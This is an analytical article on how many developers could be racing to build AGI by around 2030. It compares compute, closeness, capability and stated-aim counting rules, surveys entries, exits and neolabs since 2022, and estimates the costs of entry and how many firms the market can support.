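# How many firms could be racing to build AGI by around 2030, and what the number means for coordination

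## What counts as a firm in the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, defines it more strictly as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI of roughly this kind is near, and their companies have rivals. The number of rivals matters to anyone who hopes that developers will hold back when their systems look dangerous, because twenty developers would find it much harder to agree on terms than two.

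The number of firms in the race depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a page from a research institute that keeps databases on AI development, puts the number of companies building the most powerful systems at "a handful". Counting every company that mentions AGI in its pitch to investors gives a longer list, and counting models gives a longer one still.

Many forecasts of the field run to about 2030, although nobody knows whether AGI will arrive by then. In June 2026, the median prediction of volunteer forecasters on Metaculus put "weakly general AI", a lower bar than AGI, at June 2028. 80,000 Hours gives very roughly 40% to AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It adds that even many sceptics now expect AGI within 20 years. The choice of 2030 has more to do with computing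 power. The amount available for AI has been tripling each year, but from about 2029 its growth could drop to 50% a year as chip plants and power stations become the limit. Either AI will by then be good enough to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow and forecasters will have to make new forecasts.

### Compute and the frontier

Most ways of counting developers start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power of 26 operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP. The largest run that outsiders knew of in September 2025 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) estimates at about 5e26 FLOP.

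"The frontier" loosely means the largest or most capable models of the day, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own models at or near it. This definition is ambiguous because the largest model isn't always the most capable, so a developer can be close to the frontier in size but far from it in capability, or the reverse.

### Four rules for counting

The simplest rule is to count every organisation that has trained a model above a fixed compute threshold, such as 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP. However, developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. To find models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies it knew had enough hardware, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance. It then searched benchmark results for lesser-known developers whose models scored as well as the weaker models above the threshold. A count by compute therefore also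 relies on measures of capability in borderline cases.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes easier to cross over time. 80,000 Hours estimates that, if trends hold, a training run of about 2e28 FLOP will be possible around 2028. The 1e25 FLOP threshold would then be one two-thousandth of the largest possible run, and a firm that only repeated GPT-4's training run would still count as being in the race.

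Defining a firm in the race by how close its training compute is to that of the largest run avoids this problem. The threshold is set one or two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 or 100) below the largest training run to date, and every organisation above it counts. In September 2025 the threshold was 5e25 FLOP at one order of magnitude and 5e24 FLOP at two. The lower figure is about a quarter of the compute needed to train GPT-4.

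Metaculus based one series of forecasting questions on a list compiled by the consultancy Arb Research, according to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research*. On that list, a "leading lab" is one that has, within the last two years, performed a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time of the run. A lab therefore keeps the status for two years after a qualifying run, however much the record grows. The largest runs have been growing more than fourfold a year, so a run that just qualified at a hundredth of the record would be less than 1/1,600 of the new record two years later. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) also uses the term, in a question about labs that reach that status within two years of their founding.

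The other label is "frontier AI lab", which dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) used in a Metaculus question, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* The background to a related question, which *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* repeats on the play-money prediction market Manifold, lists four such labs as of 28 April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have joined them with roughly ten times more training compute. Membership therefore depended on compute, and the count was very sensitive to the threshold, since lowering it by a factor of about ten would have doubled the number of labs from four to eight.

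Any rule based on compute undercounts developers that use compute more efficiently. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several labs released similar models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that some of them used several times less training compute. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Epoch doubts that such copying is enough to close the gap between leaders and followers, so the undercount is probably modest, but it will be largest for the fast followers that a leader worries about.

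A rule based on measured capability deals with the fast followers directly. A developer counts if its best model scores within some margin of the best model anywhere, regardless of how much compute the developer used. The score can come from a single test or from a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges several dozen tests into one scale. But somebody has to choose the margin, and a test can't rank developers once several of them have full marks. This can happen quickly: 80,000 Hours reports that a set of mathematics problems built to stay beyond the reach of AI went from release to saturation in just over a year. The rule also misses models that developers keep in-house, because they have no public scores.

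Open-weight models also make firms harder to count. Anyone can download and run these models, and other firms fine-tune them, which means training them a little further for some purpose. A commenter on Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* pointed out that if the best model were open, dozens or even hundreds of fine-tuned versions would tie for first place, all relying on one lab's spending. Counting only organisations that trained the underlying model themselves would rightly exclude firms that merely adapt someone else's. This rule works best if most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, the first and traditionally the most expensive stage, as the commenter assumed. But according to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises on problems and learns from its successes, now takes the majority of training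 compute. None of the usual rules settles whether to count a firm that downloads an open model and then spends heavily on reinforcement learning.

The remaining rule, stated aim, counts every organisation that says it is trying to build AGI with its own models. It is the only one of the four rules that can count a neolab, a new and heavily funded research company with little or no revenue, before it has a model to show. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated when each of six neolabs would first have a frontier model, and its median dates run from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs. Until a neolab trains something large, outsiders have no training run to estimate or scores to compare. Yet it may have hired some of the best researchers in the field, and its founders may sincerely intend to build AGI.

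Firms that say they are building AGI may also not mean it. Talk of AGI helps to raise money, and a company can adopt or drop the term without changing anything it does. Counting firms by their stated aims also misses organisations that would build AGI without announcing it, such as a state programme, or a company that trains very large models for its advertising business and never uses the term.

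Which of the four to use depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to skip a month of safety testing is mostly thinking about rivals that could beat it to the next release, so closeness or capability is the better guide. A regulator who worries about what a model of a given size can do has reason to prefer the fixed threshold, because the danger doesn't shrink when somebody else trains a bigger model. Anyone asking who might be in the race in 2030 needs to consider the neolabs, even though the evidence on them is weak.

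### Models and firms

Published forecasts mostly count models, which is a poor way to estimate the number of firms because one firm can release several models a year. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) distinguishes a model, which is the trained network (such as GPT-4o), from a system, which is one or more models together with the software around them (such as ChatGPT running on GPT-4o). A firm can build several systems on each model.

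Epoch AI's projections count "notable" models (roughly, those that are widely used, highly cited, costly or record-breaking) that involve a new training run above a given size, so four such runs by one company count as four. A doubling of the total could mean that new firms have entered or that existing ones are working faster. The projections also leave out unannounced models and those whose compute can't be estimated. For thresholds well below the frontier, the true number of published models could easily be four times higher. Lawmakers also count by model. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* examines five definitions from American and European measures, all of which describe a kind of model. Joint projects cause the opposite problem, since several organisations may develop one model, and *Practical Principles* leaves it to more detailed standards to say how to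 account for them.

### Ten invented organisations

Suppose ten organisations have some claim to be in the race, and the largest training run so far used 5e27 FLOP. The scores come from an imaginary test on which the best model gets 100.

| Organisation | Largest training run of its own (FLOP) | Best score | Says it is building AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5e27 | 100 | yes |
| B | 3e27 | 98 | yes |
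| C | 1e27 | 96 | yes |
| D | 6e26 | 85 | yes |
| E | 4e26 | 84 | no |
| F | 2e26 | 93 | yes |
| G | 1.5e26 | 80 | no |
| H | 6e25 | 91 | no |
| I | none | none | yes |
| J | none | 95, with an adapted copy of C's model | no |

Seven firms (A to G) meet a fixed threshold of 1e26 FLOP. Four (A to D) are within one order of magnitude of the largest training run, which means at least 5e26 FLOP. Five (A, B, C, F and H) meet the capability rule if it requires a score of 90 or more from a model the organisation trained itself. Six (A, B, C, D, F and I) say they aim to build AGI. Only A, B and C meet all four criteria. I, the neolab, meets one, and J meets none, although its product outscores F's.

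Small changes to the rules change these counts a lot. If closeness means within two orders of magnitude instead of one, the line falls to 5e25 FLOP and the count rises from four to eight. If, over the next year, A trains a model with 2e28 FLOP and the other firms train nothing larger than before, the one-order line rises to 2e27 and only A and B remain, even though no firm has closed or given up. The fixed threshold still gives seven. If each of those seven has released three models above the threshold, a forecaster who counts models will report 21.

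### Who actually decides

A firm may also belong to a parent company that partly decides how hard it can race, since the parent has other uses for its chips. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta's laboratory to Meta. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, which they split between frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal work. It isn't clear that their frontier labs use even half of it.

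Investors and suppliers also make it harder to count firms. The list of frontier labs from April 2023 has separate entries for Microsoft and OpenAI, although Microsoft was then OpenAI's main backer and rented it the computers it used for training. A fund with small stakes in two rivals is a weaker link between them, because it may hear the plans of both but usually can't give orders to either. A cloud company that supplies all of a developer's computing has more power over it than such a fund, at least until the contract runs out. A government may be able to stop or merge the developers on its territory, in which case the number of states in the race is a better guide to the chances of a deal than the number of firms.

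Suppose that in the invented world, D and G have the same parent company, and E and F work under a government that can order both to stop. The seven firms above 1e26 FLOP then count as five decision-makers. If C also rents all its computing from B, and B is free to cut it off, a pause may need the consent of only four.

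## Who has entered and who has left since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five months later, the Metaculus list of frontier labs included only OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Google had formed Google DeepMind eight days earlier by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. In July 2023, Anthropic (2023) announced that the same four companies were founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practice.

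For a while after ChatGPT's release, the field looked settled. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures recalls that startups seemed unable to raise enough money to compete, that a handful of companies employed the leading researchers, and that the big cloud companies had each picked a partner, such as OpenAI for Microsoft and Anthropic for Amazon.

The list of four was out of date within months. The Metaculus question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved yes on 6 September 2023. That day the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which very probably triggered the resolution. Falcon had 180 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token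 gives 3.8e24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. A similar question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), resolved yes on 28 May 2024. Forecasters had put the probability of yes at 85% for the first question and 83% for the second.

A developer can also leave the frontier without any announcement, as the Abu Dhabi institute did. It never closed or publicly changed its plans, but over the next two years it released only Falcon models much smaller than the one from September 2023, while the largest training runs elsewhere grew more than twentyfold.

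In November 2025, the 67 forecasters who had answered a question from dschwarz and colleagues expected there to be six frontier labs at the end of that year. Adding the Abu Dhabi institute, a Chinese lab and Elon Musk's xAI to the original four would make seven, so the forecasters presumably thought at least one of the seven had fallen behind.

### Older counts of AGI projects

Counts based on stated aims began earlier and gave much larger numbers. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which listed 45 projects in 30 countries. A follow-up in 2020 listed 72 projects in 37 countries. Part of the increase may be due to a more thorough search.

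Most of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey were small groups at companies and universities, and very few could have paid for a training run like GPT-4's. The Metaculus list from three years later has four names. Both counts were reasonable, since a project can sincerely aim at AGI with a dozen staff and a few rented computers. But OpenAI would have seen almost none of the 72 as a threat, and someone who read the survey as a list of competitors would have concluded that the field was far too crowded for any agreement.

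The surveys also came out before investors would give a billion dollars to a lab with no product. A survey done the same way today would include several organisations that could pay for a large training run.

### How xAI got in

xAI is the fastest entrant so far. Musk founded the company in March 2023, and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus, which started with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Grok 3, released in February 2025 when the company was 23 months old, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP of training compute. Grok 4, which held the record for training compute that September, used about 25 times as much as GPT-4.

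xAI didn't exist when ChatGPT came out, but it held the compute record within three years. Other labs had already worked out how to train large language models, xAI hired people who knew how to do it, and Nvidia would sell chips to anyone who could pay. xAI's advantage was a founder who could raise billions of dollars quickly and was willing to put nearly all of it into hardware. The case shows that two years is enough for a newcomer with almost unlimited money to catch up. It is weaker evidence of how many newcomers to expect, because very few people can raise and spend that much.

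The record for compute also didn't give xAI a lasting lead in capability. FutureSearch now groups it with Google and Meta as companies that can't keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI. xAI still trains its own models, so the merger didn't reduce the number of developers, but xAI now has a parent with other uses for its money and data centres.

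One of those uses is renting computers to competitors. Reflection AI, a neolab that builds open-weight models, pays $150 million a month for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site, and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. In the weekly AI newsletter *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi suggests that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute". SpaceX may well ignore this advice. If it followed it, there would be one fewer leading developer, but the chips would still train other companies' models, and a company like Reflection might become a stronger competitor.

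### The neolab wave

Neolabs make up most of the new names. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that The Economist counted 29 of them founded over two years, with a combined $23 billion. Less than 35% of them, or at most ten, had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

Other counts vary a lot. In January 2026, Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* put the number "in the dozens", citing researchers and investors. Radical Ventures says that more than 40 neolabs raised $40 billion in three years. Another investor, Leonis Capital, has the highest count, with 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion in investment since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. The Leonis list includes robotics, models of the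 physical world and AI for science, and many of those companies have no plan to build a general system. The list is therefore a poor measure of how many firms are racing to AGI, though it is a good measure of how much money investors will put into AI research.

*The Virgin Unicorns*, a column on AI labs without products, lists twelve that have raised more than $29 billion between them. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded in 2025, has raised $16.2 billion, over half the total.

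Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case of a neolab that wants to build AGI or something beyond it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024, and its website describes a safe superintelligence as its "one goal and one product". It has about 50 staff and nothing for sale. Nvidia invested $5 billion in July 2026, bringing SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. SSI expects the money to multiply its computing power by ten within 12 months (Dina 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Because SSI publishes so little, it could train a very large model without outsiders hearing of it for some time.

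Thinking Machines Lab took a more commercial route. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and brought about 20 OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict. It raised $2 billion before it had a product, then released Tinker, a tool for customising language models. It describes its aim as AI that extends human will and judgement, so it is unclear whether it is trying to build AGI.

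One of the newest entrants is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, founded in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company wants to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December 2026, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that it had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43. He also writes that it is already running experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations, but gives no figures. FutureSearch expects it to run mostly on other companies' models, at least at first, and asks whether it is an AGI company at all. Its median date for Discovery Loop's first frontier model is January 2038, though it made that forecast on the day of the launch, before the funding round closed. A system that automates machine learning research could also train models, so it may become clear before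 then whether Discovery Loop is an AGI company.

FutureSearch argues that investors who back neolabs, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead, must be betting against superintelligence. If AI systems soon start to improve themselves, the leaders will get there first and a neolab that needs ten years will be worthless. The investment therefore pays off only if progress from today's methods stalls. Mint reports that a large subset of top AI researchers believe models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end, which the leading companies dispute. Flapping Airplanes, a neolab that has raised over $1 billion, is looking for ways to train models with much less data and computing power, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

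However, investors can make money from neolabs without having a view on superintelligence. The Leonis analysis compares the pricing of neolabs to an auction of researchers who have left big companies. If a larger firm is likely to buy the team, an investor can profit even if the neolab never trains a competitive model. This explanation seems at least as good as FutureSearch's, and it would mean that many of the new entrants will be gone by 2030.

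None of the six neolabs that FutureSearch follows has yet produced a frontier model by its definition, which requires a top-five place on a recognised index or, for unreleased models, credible outside evidence. Only two have released a general-purpose model of their own. Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters and scores about 25 on the current scale of the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used composite of tests. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scores 30, while the fifth-placed model scored 54. It is harder to tell whether either model comes within a factor of ten of the largest training run, but the scores suggest that neither company is close to the leaders.

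### Firms that left without closing

Most of the important exits happened in 2024, and none involved a bankruptcy. In November 2023, Inflection AI announced a model trained with about 1e25 FLOP, half as much as GPT-4. That was far short of 1e26 FLOP, but close enough to the largest known runs of the time to make Inflection a real competitor. Four months later, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The hiring reportedly drew the attention of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, according to The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*.

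Amazon did much the same with Adept in June 2024, and Google with Character.AI that August. In all three cases, the larger company paid to license the startup's technology and hired its leaders. The startups carried on as smaller businesses that no longer tried to compete at the frontier, so a list of registered companies would still include them.

These deals removed three small competitors, and two very large companies became more serious about building models themselves. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division. On the 2023 list, Microsoft looked as much like OpenAI's backer as a separate competitor, but it has begun training its own general-purpose models since hiring Inflection's team. Amazon used Adept's team in the same way. It is unclear whether these changes make agreement easier, because Microsoft and Amazon can afford to stay in the race much longer than Inflection or Adept could.

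Large companies have also hired founders one at a time. Verdict reports that Meta tried to buy SSI and Thinking Machines, failed, and then hired a founder from each. Daniel Gross left SSI in June 2025, and Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines by October. Two more of Thinking Machines' leaders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026. At H Company, a French startup that raised $220 million in 2024, three of the five co-founders left over "operational differences". These departures don't change the count of firms, but a neolab that has lost half its founders has lost much of what its investors paid for, because its main asset is its researchers.

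People move in the other direction too. Noam Shazeer left Google to start Character.AI, returned in the 2024 deal, and left again for OpenAI in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *Google's 30th employee and chief scientist Jeff Dean quits after 27 years* lists Shazeer's departure along with that of John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who went to Anthropic. After Dean left, Google became a founding investor in his company, so the two firms remained connected.

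### The field in December 2026

The table below covers 19 developers but omits some Chinese developers and dozens of neolabs. The "Above 1e26" column refers to training compute in FLOP, and most of its entries are judgements. "Near the top" means the developer's best public model is within a few points of the leaders on broad indices.

| Developer | Founded | Latest model or series | Above 1e26 | Near the top | Says it aims at AGI or beyond |
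|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | almost certainly | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude Fable 5.2 | almost certainly | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 (merged 2023) | Gemini Neon | almost certainly | probably | yes |
| Meta | 2013 (AI lab) | Muse Wonder | probably | probably not | yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 2023 | Grok 4 series | yes | probably not | yes |
| Microsoft | 2024 (AI division) | MAI series | unknown | no | yes |
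| Amazon | 2023 (AGI team) | Nova series | unknown | no | yes |
| Alibaba | 2023 (Qwen series) | Qwen4 Max | unknown | probably not | yes |
| ByteDance | 2023 (Seed team) | Seed series | unknown | probably not | yes |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | V series | unknown | probably not | yes |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Kimi series | unknown | probably not | yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | GLM-5.3 | unknown | no | yes |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Mistral Large series | unknown | no | no |
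| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | none public | unknown | no public model | yes |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Beam 1.0 | unknown | no | unclear |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Inkling | unknown | no | unclear |
| Ineffable Intelligence | late 2025 | none public | unknown | no public model | yes |
| AMI Labs | late 2025 | none public | unknown | no public model | unclear |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | none public | unknown | no public model | unclear |

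OpenAI and Anthropic are the easy cases. Zvi's *AI #195* (November 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and three points behind it on Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, so it has very likely passed a compute threshold that xAI passed in early 2025.

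Google's position has changed within the year. In June, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Google's models no longer held the top places on leaderboards and that it was releasing them more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November, early users were very positive about Gemini Neon. A count based strictly on capability might have dropped Google in the summer and restored it in the autumn, although it remained one of the world's largest AI developers. By contrast, Zvi's *AI #191* calls Meta's Muse Wonder oversold.

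Chinese developers are harder to classify. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. The lag in other skills may be longer or shorter. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which suggests they will struggle to match the American firms' spending unless someone else pays. Still, a leader considering a year-long pause would have reason to worry about a rival six months behind.

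The table has no column for how close each developer comes to the largest training run in compute, because nobody outside the companies knows how large that run is. If it used 5e27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4, then Grok 4 only just qualifies as within one order of magnitude, and any developer whose largest run used 1e26 FLOP no longer qualifies.

### Net growth under each rule

Under a fixed threshold of 1e26 FLOP, the field has grown from no developers at the end of 2022 to probably five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some Chinese companies may have crossed it as well. This count falls only if a firm closes or merges, so it is a poor measure of exits.

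Counting only labs whose training runs are close in size to the largest gives slower growth, from four in April 2023 to the six that forecasters expected at the end of 2025. At least three organisations joined in between, but others dropped out of the count as the largest run grew.

The number of leading developers, judged by capability, has grown from one to two or three. GPT-4 had no close competitor for about a year after its release in March 2023. Today OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, and Google is probably near them. Several other companies have come close but not stayed there, including xAI, which had the largest known training run in the world.

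The number of firms has grown most when counted by stated aim. Fourteen developers in the table say they want to build AGI or something beyond it, and only about four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Z.ai) were saying so in late 2022. Of the other ten, five are new companies and five (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance) are older companies that have since adopted the goal and already had the money and data centres.

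## What it costs to enter and to keep up

Money and data centres gave those five older companies a head start, because a rich enough firm can buy nearly everything it needs to build AGI. A developer needs chips, electricity, researchers and data to train a competitive model. It then has to train another, usually at a larger scale, before its rivals' next models make the first obsolete.

### Training runs and clusters

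In late 2025, training a frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* predicted that the price would soon approach $1 billion. That covers only the final training run. Developers also train many smaller models to test ideas, and Epoch AI reports that such experiments account for most compute spending at AI labs. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that can copy some of the leaders' discoveries, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A startup therefore needs to raise more than the price of one large run.

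Company budgets give a better idea of the cost of competing. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for the year showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI uses. This implies spending of about $9.7 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending roughly that much on computing and infrastructure each quarter. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Not all of this is a cost of entry, since OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers.

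A firm that wants its own one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, the blogger tmychow estimated that a leading data centre in 2028 would cost about $304 billion, or $152 billion if buildings and equipment add less to the price of the chips. The estimate starts from GPT-4, which cost about $63 million to train. On past trends, a 2028 model would cost about 300 times as much, or $19 billion. A three-month training run uses up a sixteenth of a data centre's four-year life, so the whole centre would cost 16 times that amount.

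tmychow's estimate is probably too high because it mostly ignores improvements in chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Three years of improvement at that rate would cut the range to roughly $70–140 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest clusters will cost about $200 billion by 2030. Very few companies could pay any of these sums from their own funds.

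### Chips and power

A firm with enough money may still be unable to get enough chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, as two bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by early 2026, up from 52% two years earlier. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers, the companies with the most data centres, would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still fall short of demand. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

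Power may be less of a bottleneck in the United States than people think, as Epoch AI has argued. It found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. But a firm starting on an undeveloped site also needs permits and a large grid connection. Anthropic avoided this by leasing from several developers at once that already had sites with access to power.

Chinese developers face American export controls as well. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's total compute, although the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

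### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of its share comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Google therefore depends much less on Nvidia than its competitors do.

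OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so figures for use look quite different from figures for ownership. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing hardware five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column shows each median as a share of 16 million H100-equivalents, a rough estimate of the world's working total at the time.

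| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five add up to about 38%. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and uses such as social media recommendation systems. In principle, a newcomer could have bid for a large share of that compute.

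Frontier labs may soon use most of the world's AI compute, leaving a smaller share for other firms. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their combined share grows by a third each year. That share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this to happen faster. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, he says Anthropic and OpenAI are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40–50% of what is added in 2027. New chips do much more work per watt than old ones, so the two companies could control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

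Patel says this is because the two companies can outbid everyone else. Compute costs about $10–15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. A rival that earns less from the same chips may do better by renting them out, as SpaceX did when it leased an entire data centre to Anthropic. But Patel thinks the two companies might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% or more of the new compute in 2028, and that Google, Meta and Amazon may not want to sell that much at any price.

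### Researchers and data

Early-career research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Salaries are a small part of total costs. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If each of them cost $1 million a year, payroll would be $5.3 billion, while the company spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. Hiring is difficult because few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them already have well-paid jobs. Neolabs have made more progress on this barrier than on the others, because investors fund them mainly for their researchers.

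Data seems to be the weakest barrier. *AI in 2030* predicts that good human-written text will become scarce, but argues that synthetic data (text or worked solutions generated by models) can make up much of the shortfall. So a developer with plenty of compute can generate some of the data it lacks. Established firms still have some advantage in data. *Neural Network Effects*, written by economists for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes a loop in which better models attract more users, whose data helps improve the next model. Large technology companies also have their users' posts and videos.

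### Paying for it every year

One good fundraising round can get a firm into the race, but staying in takes revenue or very patient backers. The $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised would cover Anthropic's computing bill for less than three months.

Anthropic can pay such bills because its revenue has grown so quickly. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers the company's filing for a stock market listing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also made an operating loss of $567 million, one quarter after its first operating profit. Anthropic blamed the loss on $5 billion of short-term computing deals, which cost much more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads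 Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

Multiyear compute deals are cheaper than short leases but harder to get out of. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with some commitments running to 2045. A smaller firm would struggle to find suppliers willing to sign contracts like these, so it would have to pay the higher prices of short leases with less money to spend.

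### How fixed cost limits the number of firms

Economists have a simple textbook model of how many firms a market can support. Suppose N identical firms sell interchangeable products and each chooses how much to supply. Customers spend a total of S per year, however many firms there are. Each firm must pay a fixed cost F to have a competitive product, regardless of how many customers it serves.

Each firm's revenue is S/N. A firm that supplies more also pushes down the price of what it already sells, so firms limit supply, especially when there are few of them. In equilibrium, the profit margin on each sale is 1/N of the price, so each firm's profit before fixed cost is S/N × 1/N = S/N². Firms keep entering until the next one couldn't cover the fixed cost F, which leaves about √(S/F) firms, rounded down.

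If S is $300 billion and F is $10 billion (both invented figures), five firms can survive, each making $12 billion before fixed cost. A sixth would bring that down to $8.3 billion, so it stays out. If F triples to $30 billion and S doesn't change, only three firms can survive. If S also triples, to $900 billion, the market supports five again. A rising cost of training therefore reduces the number of firms only when it rises faster than customer spending.

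Actual fixed costs are hard to pin down, but OpenAI's budget gives a rough idea of F. If half of its $50 billion for compute in 2026 goes to research and training, F is at least $25 billion a year. Two firms with that fixed cost would need combined revenue of $100 billion a year. Three would need $225 billion, and five would need $625 billion, about nine times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. This suggests that customers don't yet spend enough to support five developers on OpenAI's scale.

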